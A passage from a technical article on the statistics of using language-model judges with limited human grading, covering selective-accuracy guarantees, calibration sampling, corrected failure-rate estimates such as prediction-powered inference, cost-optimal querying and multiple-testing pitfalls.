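Suppose that half of all batches have one verdict confident enough to accept, which is wrong, and the other half have 99, which are all right. The FDR is 50%, because in half of the batches every accepted verdict is wrong, and in the rest none are. The selective error rate is 1%, because one in 100 accepted verdicts is wrong across all batches. The FDR is the natural measure for someone who will act on the accepted verdicts from a single batch, and the selective error rate is the natural measure for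 someone who pools them from many batches. The two are nearly equal when every batch has many accepted verdicts and a similar error rate.

Another difference is whether a guarantee holds for the evaluator's own calibration sample or only on average over possible samples. The bound in *Trust or Escalate* fails for at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration samples. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim for the average instead, in order to accept more verdicts. (Their method has no connection with *ScopeBench*.) They choose the most lenient threshold at which

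$$\text{disagreements} + 1 \le \alpha \times \text{accepted calibration cases}.$$

With no disagreements, this takes 20 accepted cases for a 5% target and 100 for a 1% target, less than half as many as the exact binomial bound at 90% confidence. In tests on three sets of human preferences with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. With an average so close to the limit, many individual runs probably exceeded it. That may be acceptable for a company that recalibrates its judge every week, but an evaluator who calibrates once and publishes one claim has more reason to collect the extra cases needed for the stronger guarantee.

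### A second attempt before calling a human

A judge may be uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a second mode for judging factual answers, which uses web search. The judge first assesses the answer without outside sources. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the new uncertainty is above a second threshold, the system sends the case to a human.

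With a 20% error target and Qwen3-8B as the judge, this raised coverage on two sets of difficult questions. Coverage rose from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, which contains search-engine questions, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the change of prompt. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%, but the second mode raised it to 57% even without search results. Adding the search results raised it by another 17 percentage points.

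The guarantee behind these coverage figures is weaker than it seems. The theorem applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched all pairs in the calibration data for the one with the highest coverage. Unlike fixed-sequence testing, this search can skip pairs that fail and keep any that passes. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, and each could pass by luck.

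An appendix gives a correction that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, this lowers $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.00000005 and raises the number of cases needed for a 5% bound with no disagreements from 59 to 328. The correction reduced coverage at the 20% target from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but only from 100% to 93% on an easier set of trivia questions.

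Average error rates stayed below the target without the correction, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Instead of applying the correction, an evaluator who needs a proven bound can use part of the graded sample to choose a pair of thresholds and the rest to test only that pair, with the full $\delta$.

In the main experiments, another language model checked each answer for correctness against reference answers. The abstentions were also hypothetical, since no human reviewed them. The study shows that the second mode can make a judge more certain and more accurate on factual questions, but it did not measure agreement with human graders. The web would be little help for many safety verdicts, such as whether an agent exceeded its permissions.

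### When confidence stops tracking agreement

Jung and colleagues justify testing thresholds in order by observing that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. Later papers call this the monotonicity assumption. It can fail even when the judge chooses between only two outputs. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against its confidence and found that agreement did not always rise with confidence, whether confidence was measured by the model's own probabilities or by simulated annotators. Training a small network to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people improved results, though unevenly across datasets.

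A judge's confidence tracks human agreement less well when it has more options to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 candidates. They compared agreement at 20 confidence thresholds and measured how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a more lenient one. This frequency, called the ranking loss, is 0 if confidence tracks agreement perfectly and about 0.5 if the order is random. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, it rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. The judge spreads its probability over more candidates, so even a correct choice may get a low score.

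Over the same range, the share of runs in which the ordinary method met its agreement target fell from 82% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of monotonicity, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The argument for fixed-sequence testing given above does not rely on monotonicity, so if the evaluator follows the sequence strictly, a confidence score that tracks agreement badly should reduce coverage but not affect the error rate. Chance also affects the measurement, because a threshold whose true agreement rate is exactly on target will miss it in about half of held-out samples. Monotonicity matters if the evaluator skips thresholds that fail or assumes that the most confident verdicts need the least checking.

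To remedy this, Li and colleagues split the decision into two steps. The judge first draws up a shortlist calibrated to contain the human favourite with a probability of, say, 90%. If it is confident enough, it then picks one candidate from the shortlist, also with a 90% target, which gives 81% overall. With ten candidates, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's coverage on summaries from 50% to 64% and the share of runs that met the target from 73% to 96%. The combined guarantee requires its own monotonicity assumption, that the shortlist does not omit the human favourite more often when the judge is confident. A judge that only passes or fails an output avoids the dilution because it has just two options, but one that assigns each output to one of twenty types of violation could run into it.

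### How to choose the calibration cases

All these methods need calibration cases that resemble the cases the judge will decide. The formal condition is exchangeability, and the exact binomial bound also needs the cases to be independent. Drawing the calibration outputs at random from the batch under evaluation is the simplest way to meet both conditions. Grades from an earlier version of the model may not meet either.

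In the running example, the evaluator should draw single outputs from across the 1,000 scenarios. Grading all 20 outputs in each of 12 scenarios would also produce 240 grades, but the judge may be right or wrong about all the outputs in a scenario together. The evaluator would then have little more than 12 independent pieces of evidence, even though the binomial formula assumes 240.

The judge also cannot pick the calibration cases freely. Suppose that half of the outputs above the threshold are easy, and that the judge is always right about those and wrong about 20% of the rest. Its selective error rate is 10%. If people grade 45 of the easy outputs, they will find no disagreements, and the formula will give an upper bound of 5%. If the 45 outputs were instead drawn at random from all those above the threshold, the chance of finding no disagreements would be less than 1%.

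Grades from the filter in the last section are also unsuitable, because they provide almost no information about the judge's clearances. If the evaluator recorded every case's selection probability, weighting can correct the estimate, but the number of disagreements is no longer binomial, so the evaluator needs a different bound.

The one safe way to save calibration grades with the judge is to fix a confidence threshold in advance and have people grade only a random sample of the cases above it. They can skip the cases below it during calibration because they will grade those later anyway. If half of all cases are above the threshold, a 5% bound then takes 45 grades instead of about 90.

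*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects calibration cases deliberately, for a different purpose. The goal is to estimate how strongly a judge's scores correlate with human scores, using only five to 50 human grades. The method draws 20 random subsets of outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then grade the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the full dataset.

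Across 75 combinations of judge and grading task, the average error of the estimate was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human grades for the same accuracy. But it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, so an evaluator who uses it once can expect a small advantage at best. It also assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is typical of how the judge agrees with people. That could be false if all the models make the same mistakes.

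Unell and colleagues aim for a single estimate with a small error and do not offer an unbiased estimate or a confidence bound. Their method could help an evaluator discard weak judges early, but the evaluator should draw a new random sample to certify the judge that remains.

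## Estimating an overall failure rate instead of finding individual failures

Many decisions depend on a model's overall failure rate, such as whether a new model fails more often than the last one or whether it stays under a regulator's limit of, say, 5%. These decisions require an estimate of that rate with a valid margin of error. A list of failing scenarios can't provide one, because failures outside the list also count towards the rate.

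A rate is also easier to establish. The evaluator makes one claim instead of 1,000, and every human grade contributes to it, whichever scenario the output came from. But very different models can have the same rate. A rate of 2% in 20,000 outputs means 400 failures, which could be every output in 20 scenarios or one output in each of 400 scenarios.

An evaluator can measure how often the judge errs and use that to estimate the overall failure rate from the share of outputs it flags. Alternatively, the evaluator can have people grade a random sample of outputs and use their grades to correct the judge's average.

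### Working backwards from the flag rate

As the opening section explained, if the true failure rate is $\theta$, the expected flag rate is $(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\theta + (1 - \text{specificity})$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The numerator removes the flags the judge would produce even if every output were good. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder, because each extra percentage point of failures adds less than one point of flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues proposed using it with a confidence interval for language-model judges.

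The estimated failure rate is very sensitive to the judge's specificity when failures are rare. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 12% of outputs. If its specificity is 0.95, the estimate is 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. If its specificity is 0.92, the estimate is 0.04/0.82, or 4.9%, which puts the model under a 5% limit that it would otherwise exceed. With specificity held at 0.95, lowering the sensitivity by three points, to 0.87, only raises the estimate from 8.2% to 8.5%. Humans would have to grade many good outputs to tell the two specificities apart, because even 200 leave a margin of error of about three percentage points on a specificity of 0.95.

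*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The estimated specificity of 0.968 depends on three errors, so the true rate of false matches could be anywhere from under 1% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study drew new values of sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. When the model classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gave a negative rate, which the study replaced with zero.

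### Testing the rate against a limit

*Noisy but Valid* uses the same relationship to certify that a model is safe enough. Its null hypothesis is that the overall failure rate is at or above a limit $L$, so rejecting it counts in the model's favour. In earlier sections, rejecting the null hypothesis meant accusing the model of failing too often. The test has four steps:

1. People grade a small sample, from which the evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity $s$ and its false-flag rate $f$, which is 1 − specificity.
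2. The evaluator converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags, $L' = f + (s-f)L$.
3. The evaluator lowers $L'$ by a margin that allows for chance.
4. The model passes if the judge's flag rate on the large ungraded set is below the result.

For a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe model, the cut-off is

$$L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n} + L^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}},$$

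where $n$ is the number of outputs with only a judge's verdict, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-graded sample. The last two terms allow for errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$.

The judge from the opening example flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, so a 5% limit on failures becomes a 9.25% limit on flags. For a model that fails 2% of the time, with 20,000 judged outputs and 500 human grades, 10 of them failures, the margin is about 1.8 points and the cut-off is 7.5%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 0.3 points. *Noisy but Valid* calls the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap".

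The judge flags about 6.7% of this model's outputs, so the model should pass, but because of errors in the estimates it passes only about three-quarters of the time. An ordinary test on the 500 human grades alone would pass it about 97% of the time. The paper derives a condition for when the judge-based test has more power than a test on human grades alone. Meeting this condition in the example would require the judge's false-flag rate to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

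The guarantee is also weaker than those in earlier sections. The theorem limits the risk of a wrong certification to the chosen level plus a remainder, which shrinks as the numbers of judged outputs, graded failures and graded good outputs grow. With only ten graded failures, the remainder may not be negligible, and according to the paper, its approximations can be poor when failures are rare.

In its experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, tests that used human grades to correct the judge directly usually had more power. The argument for modelling the judge's error rates instead is that they show whether it misses failures or flags too much, which an evaluator can then try to fix. On the toxic comments, for example, combining several prompts raised the judge's sensitivity and lowered its false-flag rate.

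### Limiting the error rates to a plausible range

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate together, by choosing the values that make the observed grades and verdicts most likely. To reduce noise, it restricts sensitivity and the false-flag rate to 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 75% probability, given the graded cases and a neutral starting assumption. Suppose the judge flags 9 of 10 graded failures and 25 of 490 good outputs. Sensitivity would then be restricted to between about 71% and 94%, and the false-flag rate to between about 4% and 6.5%.

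These limits add some bias but reduce variance. In the paper's tests, they reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without them. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human grades were scarce.

If the limits are wrong, however, the estimate may stay biased no matter how many outputs people and the judge grade. The paper proves this for a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values. In that case, a mistake in the false-flag rate causes $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity, or 49 times as much when the failure rate $\theta$ is 2%. The theory also doesn't cover limits calculated from the same human grades as the estimate, so the method offers a better estimate but not a guaranteed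 margin of error.

### When the judge's error rates do not carry over

All of these corrections assume that the judge errs as often on the ungraded outputs as on the graded ones. This holds on average if the graded outputs are a random sample from the same batch. But the method is appealing partly because the sample need not be random. An evaluator could collect 100 known failures and 100 good outputs from old tests, measure the judge's error rates once, and reuse them for every new model.

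*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that reusing a judge's error rates across models is safe only if the judge's verdict depends on whether an answer is right, and not on which model wrote it. The paper tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with error rates shared between the models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points (95% confidence interval: 19 to 49).

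The correction made things worse because the judge was much less accurate at grading Gemma. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

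Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models does not always reveal the problem. In mathematics, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the check found no clear difference in how well the judge graded them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The paper recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those values look poor.

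### Correcting with randomly chosen human grades

The other approach does not need the judge's error rates. Let $H$ be the human grade of an output, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let $G$ be the judge's score, for example its estimated probability of failure. The evaluator sends the output to graders with a known probability $h$, and $T$ is 1 if they grade it and 0 otherwise. The output then counts as

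$$G + (H-G)\,\frac{T}{h},$$

and the average of these values over all outputs is the estimated failure rate.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge. The average of $T$ over the random draw is $h$, so the average of the whole expression is $G + (H - G) = H$. Suppose the judge gives a harmless output a score of 0.8 and the query probability is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, the output counts as 0.8. Otherwise, a human grades it 0 and it counts as $0.8 - 0.8/0.1 = -7.2$. The average is zero, the correct grade. A bad judge widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate, as long as $h$ is above zero for every output and the evaluator sets it without knowing the human grade.

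When $h$ is the same for every output, statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. It subtracts the judge's average error in the graded sample from its average over all outputs. Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 20,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500, the judge flags 34 and people find 10 failures, so the judge overstates the rate by 24/500, or 4.8 points. The corrected estimate is 1.9%.

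A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that the evaluator chooses to minimise the variance. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's contribution. The table compares the standard errors, which measure typical sampling error, for 500 random human grades in this example.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
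| Correction by the judge's error rates | 1.2 |
| Correction by human grades, weight 1 | 1.0 |
| Human grades alone | 0.63 |
| Correction by human grades, best weight (about 0.26) | 0.55 |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the judge, because false flags greatly outnumber failures and add noise. The best weight avoids this by giving the judge about a quarter of its usual influence.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering of the corrections holds generally. With a large random sample and an imperfect judge, correcting by human grades always has a smaller variance than correcting by error rates, even with a weight of 1. The best weight gives the smallest variance, and estimating all three rates together by maximum likelihood, without limits on the error rates, achieves the same variance.

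The error-rate correction does worse because it uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the number of graded outputs that failed. In a random sample, that number is valuable evidence about the overall failure rate. The error-rate correction is more suitable when the evaluator deliberately collected equal numbers of good and bad outputs, because the number of failures then reflects only that choice.

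Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set as human-graded. With the error-rate correction, the 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1. The average widths were 0.35 to 0.44 with a weight of 1 and 0.27 to 0.30 with the best weight.

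This comparison does not include an interval based on human grades alone. An ordinary 90% interval from 41 to 49 human grades would be about 0.25 wide, so these judges, which often disagreed with people, may have added no precision.

An unbiased method can also give an inaccurate estimate in a particular sample. In the biology comparison above, PPI++ with separate calibration grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Its 95% interval started at 5.9 points, just above the true lead.

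### How many outputs should people grade?

With a fixed budget, the evaluator can have people grade a larger share of a few outputs or a smaller share of many. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best balance. Let $v$ be the variance of the human grades and $e$ the judge's mean squared error, the average of $(H-G)^2$. If people grade each of $N$ outputs with probability $h$, the variance of the estimated rate is

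$$\frac{1}{N}\left(v - e + \frac{e}{h}\right).$$

If a judge's score costs $c_G$ and a human grade costs $c_H$, the expected total cost is $N(c_G + h\,c_H)$. The query probability that gives the smallest variance for a fixed cost is

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H} \cdot \frac{e}{v-e}}.$$

If this exceeds 1, or if $e$ is at least as large as $v$, the judge is not worth using and people should grade everything.

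For example, suppose the human grades have a variance of 0.25, the judge's mean squared error is 0.10, and a human grade costs 100 times as much as a judge's score. Then $h = \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.10/0.15}$, so people should grade about 8% of outputs. With a budget large enough for 1,000 human grades, the judge scores about 10,900 outputs and people grade about 890 of them. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the evaluator spends the whole budget on human grades. The variance is about half as large for the same cost, if the evaluator has 10,900 outputs to score.

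The rule gives a different answer when failures are rare. In the running example, the variance of the human grades is 0.0196 but the mean squared error of the judge's flags is 0.051, so people should grade everything. The evaluator can improve the judge's scores by replacing each verdict with the chance that the output is bad, which is 27% for a flagged output and 0.2% for an unflagged one. At the same cost ratio, the best $h$ is then 18%, and the estimate's variance is 14% lower than with human grades alone.

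Varying $h$ from output to output helps much more here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that $h$ should be proportional to the judge's typical error on outputs of that kind, up to a maximum of 1. If the judge's probability of failure, $q$, is accurate, this typical error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.44 for flagged outputs and 0.046 for the others. Under this rule, people grade about 67% of flagged outputs and 7% of unflagged ones, for a total of about 2,190 of the 20,000. The standard error is 0.16 points, compared with 0.29 for human grades alone at the same cost, so the variance is about a third as large.

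The evaluator has to estimate these quantities before knowing how many grades to collect. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, using settings learned from comparisons of other models. The varying rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. However, that rater was a majority vote of ten answers from a larger language model, so the result does not show how much human grading the method would save.

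When they had no earlier data, they learned the settings from the first 200 expensive grades, and the improvement was smaller. Those 200 grades alone would give a typical error of at most 3.5 points, so an evaluator who needs only a rough estimate could stop there. On a question-answering dataset with real human grades, varying $h$ was only slightly better than the best fixed rate, because the judge's stated uncertainty did not identify its errors well enough.

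### Stopping when the margin is small enough

The standard errors above apply to a sample whose size the evaluator fixes in advance. An evaluator who keeps grading until the margin looks small enough needs an interval that remains valid at any stopping time. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, provide one with a method called AAELI. It handles outputs one at a time:

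1. One or more cheap judges score the output.
2. A model trained on earlier human grades predicts the human grade and how uncertain it is.
3. The evaluator sets a query probability in proportion to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum, and draws at random.
4. Using the judges' scores and any human grade, the evaluator updates an e-process against every possible value of the failure rate.
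5. The interval covers all the values whose e-process is still below 20, for 95% confidence.

Ville's inequality guarantees that the interval is valid no matter when the evaluator stops. The proof assumes that the outputs are independent draws from a stable population and that the human grades are correct, but it assumes nothing about the judges.

Gao and colleagues estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to narrow the interval to a width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. At the same width, it needed 483 labels instead of 566 to estimate the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate how common misinformation was in headlines. These tests reused existing human labels.

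Being able to stop at any time requires more human grades. On Chatbot Arena, where the agreement rate was about 62%, an evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance could get a 95% interval of the same width as AAELI's from about 360 random human grades, without a judge. AAELI is therefore most useful when outputs keep arriving or when the precision a decision requires isn't known in advance.

The method learns from human grades which outputs to send for human grading. In simulations, this learned rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than uniform random selection to reach an interval width of 0.06. Choosing outputs by the judges' own uncertainty did about as well as uniform selection, and choosing those on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse. The intervals stayed valid even when all the simulated judges were biased in the same direction or shared a blind spot covering about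 8% of cases.

### Where to query for a rate and where to query for failures

People should grade the outputs on which the judge is unreliable when they want to estimate a rate, and the scenarios where the judge's evidence of failure is strongest when they want to find failures. In each scenario in the table, an accurate judge gives all 20 outputs the same probability of failure. The middle column shows the typical error that determines how often to query when estimating a rate. The last column shows the query probability under Xu and colleagues' e-value rule with $\gamma$ = 0.5, where the judge's guess $F$ is computed against a failure rate of 50%.

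| Judge's probability of failure | Priority for estimating the rate | Query probability for finding failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 0.30 | almost 1 |
| 99% | 0.10 | almost 1 |

An output with a 99% chance of failure is as low a priority for human grading as one with a 1% chance if the aim is to estimate the failure rate, because the evaluator already knows roughly what people will find in both cases. But someone who wants to report individual failures needs people to confirm the 99% cases and can leave out the 1% cases. The two aims can still favour the same outputs when failures are rare. In the running example, the outputs the judge flags are the most likely to be failures and also the ones it most often gets wrong.

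Grades collected to find failures can be used to estimate the overall failure rate only if every output had a nonzero, recorded chance of selection. In the opening example, grading only the 67 flagged outputs gave a lower bound of 1.8%. The other 933 had no chance of selection, so the correction would require dividing by zero, and the human grades alone are consistent with a rate as high as 95.1%.

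If people also grade a random 93 of the 933 unflagged outputs, and each failure they find there counts as about ten, the estimated failure rate is unbiased. However, they have about an 81% chance of finding neither of the two missed failures. If they find neither, the estimate is 1.8%, and at 95% confidence there could still be as many as 28 missed failures.

Grades collected to estimate an overall rate rarely help much in finding individual failures. Two thousand grades spread evenly over 1,000 scenarios give only two per scenario. Even if both outputs fail, the scenario's e-value is 100, which counts as a discovery at $\alpha$ = 0.1 only if at least 100 scenarios qualify together. If the judge influenced which outputs people read within a scenario, the ordinary e-value is not valid, and the evaluator needs the recorded selection probabilities to correct it.

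An evaluator who wants to estimate the overall failure rate and find individual failures from the same grades can select whole scenarios for human grading, each with a positive, recorded probability. The earlier design does this by grading the top 70 scenarios for certain and a random 30 of the other 930. The multiplier of 31 for the random group then applies to the estimated rate as well as to the e-values. The estimate is unbiased but rough, because ten failures in one scenario from the random group raise it by about 1.6 percentage points.

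## Does the judge have to be independent of the human grade?

Two kinds of independence are always required, and some methods need a third. The coin toss that decides whether people grade a scenario must be independent of what they would find there. The judge must also not influence the graders' verdicts. The third requirement is that the judge's guess $Q$ be statistically independent of the human p-value $P$ when the null hypothesis is true.

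| Method | Independent coin | Uninfluenced graders | Independent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active e-values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active p-value of Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter that counts all 1,000 scenarios | No coin | Yes | No |
| Testing only the selected scenarios | No coin | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller p-value of Kuang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Density-based p-value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
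| Joint-law p-value | Yes | Yes | No, but the evaluator must know how they are related |
| Selective judging | Yes, to draw the calibration sample | Yes | No |
| Estimate of the overall failure rate | Yes | Yes | No |

An independent coin is easy to provide because a computer's random number has no connection with the outputs, even if the judge sets the coin's bias. The budgeted design uses one random number for all 1,000 draws, so the draws depend on each other but not on the grades. But if graders take over part of the selection by skipping scenarios they find confusing, the real chance of grading no longer matches the recorded one. Giving each skipped scenario an e-value of 0 keeps a list of failures valid, but there is no equally harmless substitute when estimating the overall failure rate.

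### Why the two statistics are rarely independent

The judge and the graders usually read the same outputs. Suppose a scenario's true failure rate is exactly 5%, so the null hypothesis holds. By chance, one batch of 20 outputs contains no failures and another contains four. Graders find more failures in the second batch, and any competent judge flags more outputs there too.

The judge in the running example flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. The correlation between the number of flags and the number of failures in such a scenario is 0.64, even if the judge's errors are completely random. The correlation would be zero only if the judge flagged good and bad outputs equally often, and then its scores would be useless for choosing what to grade.

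The active e-value, the general active p-value and the filter all allow the judge's score to be correlated with the human grade. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence can get a far higher error rate than the stated one.

### Testing only the flagged scenarios

Suppose the null hypothesis is true in all 1,000 scenarios, so the human p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the judge predicts them almost perfectly. The evaluator sends the 100 scenarios with the smallest predicted p-values to graders and runs BH at $\alpha$ = 0.1 on the 100 human p-values, without counting the other 900 scenarios.

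On average, the $i$-th smallest of 1,000 such p-values is $i/1001$. With K = 100, the BH limit at rank $i$ is $0.1\,i/100 = i/1000$, which is slightly larger. If the p-values equaled their averages, they would pass at every rank, and the evaluator would report all 100 scenarios as failures. Because real p-values vary, this happens in about half of runs, but the evaluator makes at least one false claim in about 96% of all runs. Every discovery is false here, so the FDR is also about 96%, instead of the intended 10%.

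A more accurate judge makes the error worse. The next table varies how well the judge's 100 selections match the smallest human p-values.

| The judge picks its 100 scenarios at random from | Runs with at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenarios | 10% |
| The 500 with the smallest human p-values | 20% |
| The 200 with the smallest human p-values | 50% |
| The 100 with the smallest human p-values | 96% |

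A judge that picks at random does no harm, because the 100 p-values it picks are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the judge picks only from the smallest fifth, the p-values lie between 0 and about 0.2, so each is five times as likely to fall below any small limit as one picked at random. Running BH with K = 1,000, as the filter does, keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 10% in this example, however the judge picks.

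Screening out hypotheses before the final test is sometimes valid. According to Xu and colleagues, two-stage methods in genetics often do this. For example, researchers looking for pairs of genes that interact may first test each gene's separate effect and keep only the promising genes. They can then ignore the discarded pairs because the first statistic is independent of the second, or because they know how the two are related. Neither justification applies to a judge and graders who read the same text.

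### Using different outputs for the judge and the graders

Evaluators of AI models can often create the missing independence by generating more outputs. The judge reads one batch of 20 outputs from each scenario, and people grade a second batch that the judge has not seen. If the model generates every output independently, a chance excess of failures in the first batch does not make failures in the second more likely. A judge that reads only the prompt is independent of the graded outputs for the same reason.

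This arrangement works even if the judge misreads a harmless phrase in the prompt. The mistake makes people grade the scenario unnecessarily, but it does not make failures more common in the second batch, so the evaluator can legitimately limit the test to the selected scenarios.

In the earlier example with 20 bad scenarios among 1,000, ranking by a separate batch still puts 18 or 19 of the bad ones in the top 100. An evaluator who then runs BH with K = 100 finds about 16 of them on average, compared with about 11 with K = 1,000 on the same human grades.

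If outputs are expensive to generate, as with long agent runs, the evaluator may have to split the existing 20 into two batches of ten. This halves the human grading but weakens the evidence it provides. At a failure rate of 30%, ten outputs have a 35% chance of containing at least four failures, enough for a p-value of about 0.001. Twenty outputs have a 58% chance of containing at least six, enough for a p-value of 0.0003.

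Splitting also fails if the two batches are related, for instance because an agent keeps a memory between runs. Xu and colleagues mention the same problem with data that depend on each other over time. They also mention data fission, a group of techniques that add randomness to split one measurement into two independent parts, but these techniques require the data to follow a known type of distribution.

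### The density-based p-value

If $Q$ and $P$ are independent, an evaluator can also avoid the penalty that the general active p-value imposes after a query. Xu and colleagues describe a version that reports $P$ itself after a query and $Q$ otherwise. The query probability is

$$h(Q) = 1 - \frac{\eta\,\ell}{f(Q)},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $Q$ under the null hypothesis, $\ell$ is the smallest value of that density, and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. A judge that sees failures everywhere produces small values of $Q$ too often. The density is high there, so the rule queries those cases more often.

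To see why the result is valid, consider the cases that nobody grades. The density of $Q$ at a value $q$ is $f(q)$, and the chance of no query is $\eta\ell/f(q)$. Their product is $\eta\ell$ for every $q$, so the values of $Q$ that the evaluator reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however distorted the judge's guesses were. They contribute $\eta\ell s$ to the chance of a report at or below $s$. The evaluator queries the remaining share, $1-\eta\ell$. If $P$ is independent of $Q$, choosing cases by $Q$ does not change the distribution of $P$, so

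$$\Pr(\tilde P \le s) = \eta\ell\, s + (1-\eta\ell)\Pr(P \le s) \le s.$$

The proof uses independence only for the queried cases. Without it, their contribution could be as large as $\Pr(P \le s)$, which is at most $s$, so the total is at most $(1+\eta\ell)s$. Since $\eta\ell$ cannot exceed 1, dependence can at most double the error rate if the density is exactly right. This is a much less serious problem than testing only the flagged scenarios.

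Xu and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 200,000 pairs of cheap and expensive statistics at each level of correlation. They used the exact density and $\eta$ = 1, so they queried one third of the null cases. At a threshold of 0.05, the share of true null hypotheses rejected was 0.0499 with no correlation, 0.0572 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.0794 with a correlation of 1. The bound above is 0.083 for this setting. In another simulation, where the cheap and expensive p-values had a rank correlation of 0.95 (their rankings agreed almost perfectly), the rate was 0.072.

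In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the density. If $\delta$ is half the area between the estimated and true densities, and $P$ is valid and independent of $Q$, the error rate at any threshold rises by at most $\eta\delta$. At a threshold of 0.05, a $\delta$ of 0.01 adds at most one percentage point. But a lone discovery among 1,000 scenarios requires a p-value of 0.0001, and at that threshold the bound allows about 100 times the intended error rate.

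The FDR also depends on how the density is estimated. In simulations with 5,000 hypotheses, independent statistics and a target FDR of 5%, Xu and colleagues found an FDR of 4.0% when they used the true density. When they estimated the density from 250 known null cases, a fitted curve of the right general shape gave 4.1%, but a histogram with 20 bars gave 7.9%. More calibration data did not remove the histogram's error, because its bars were too wide to follow the steep density near zero.

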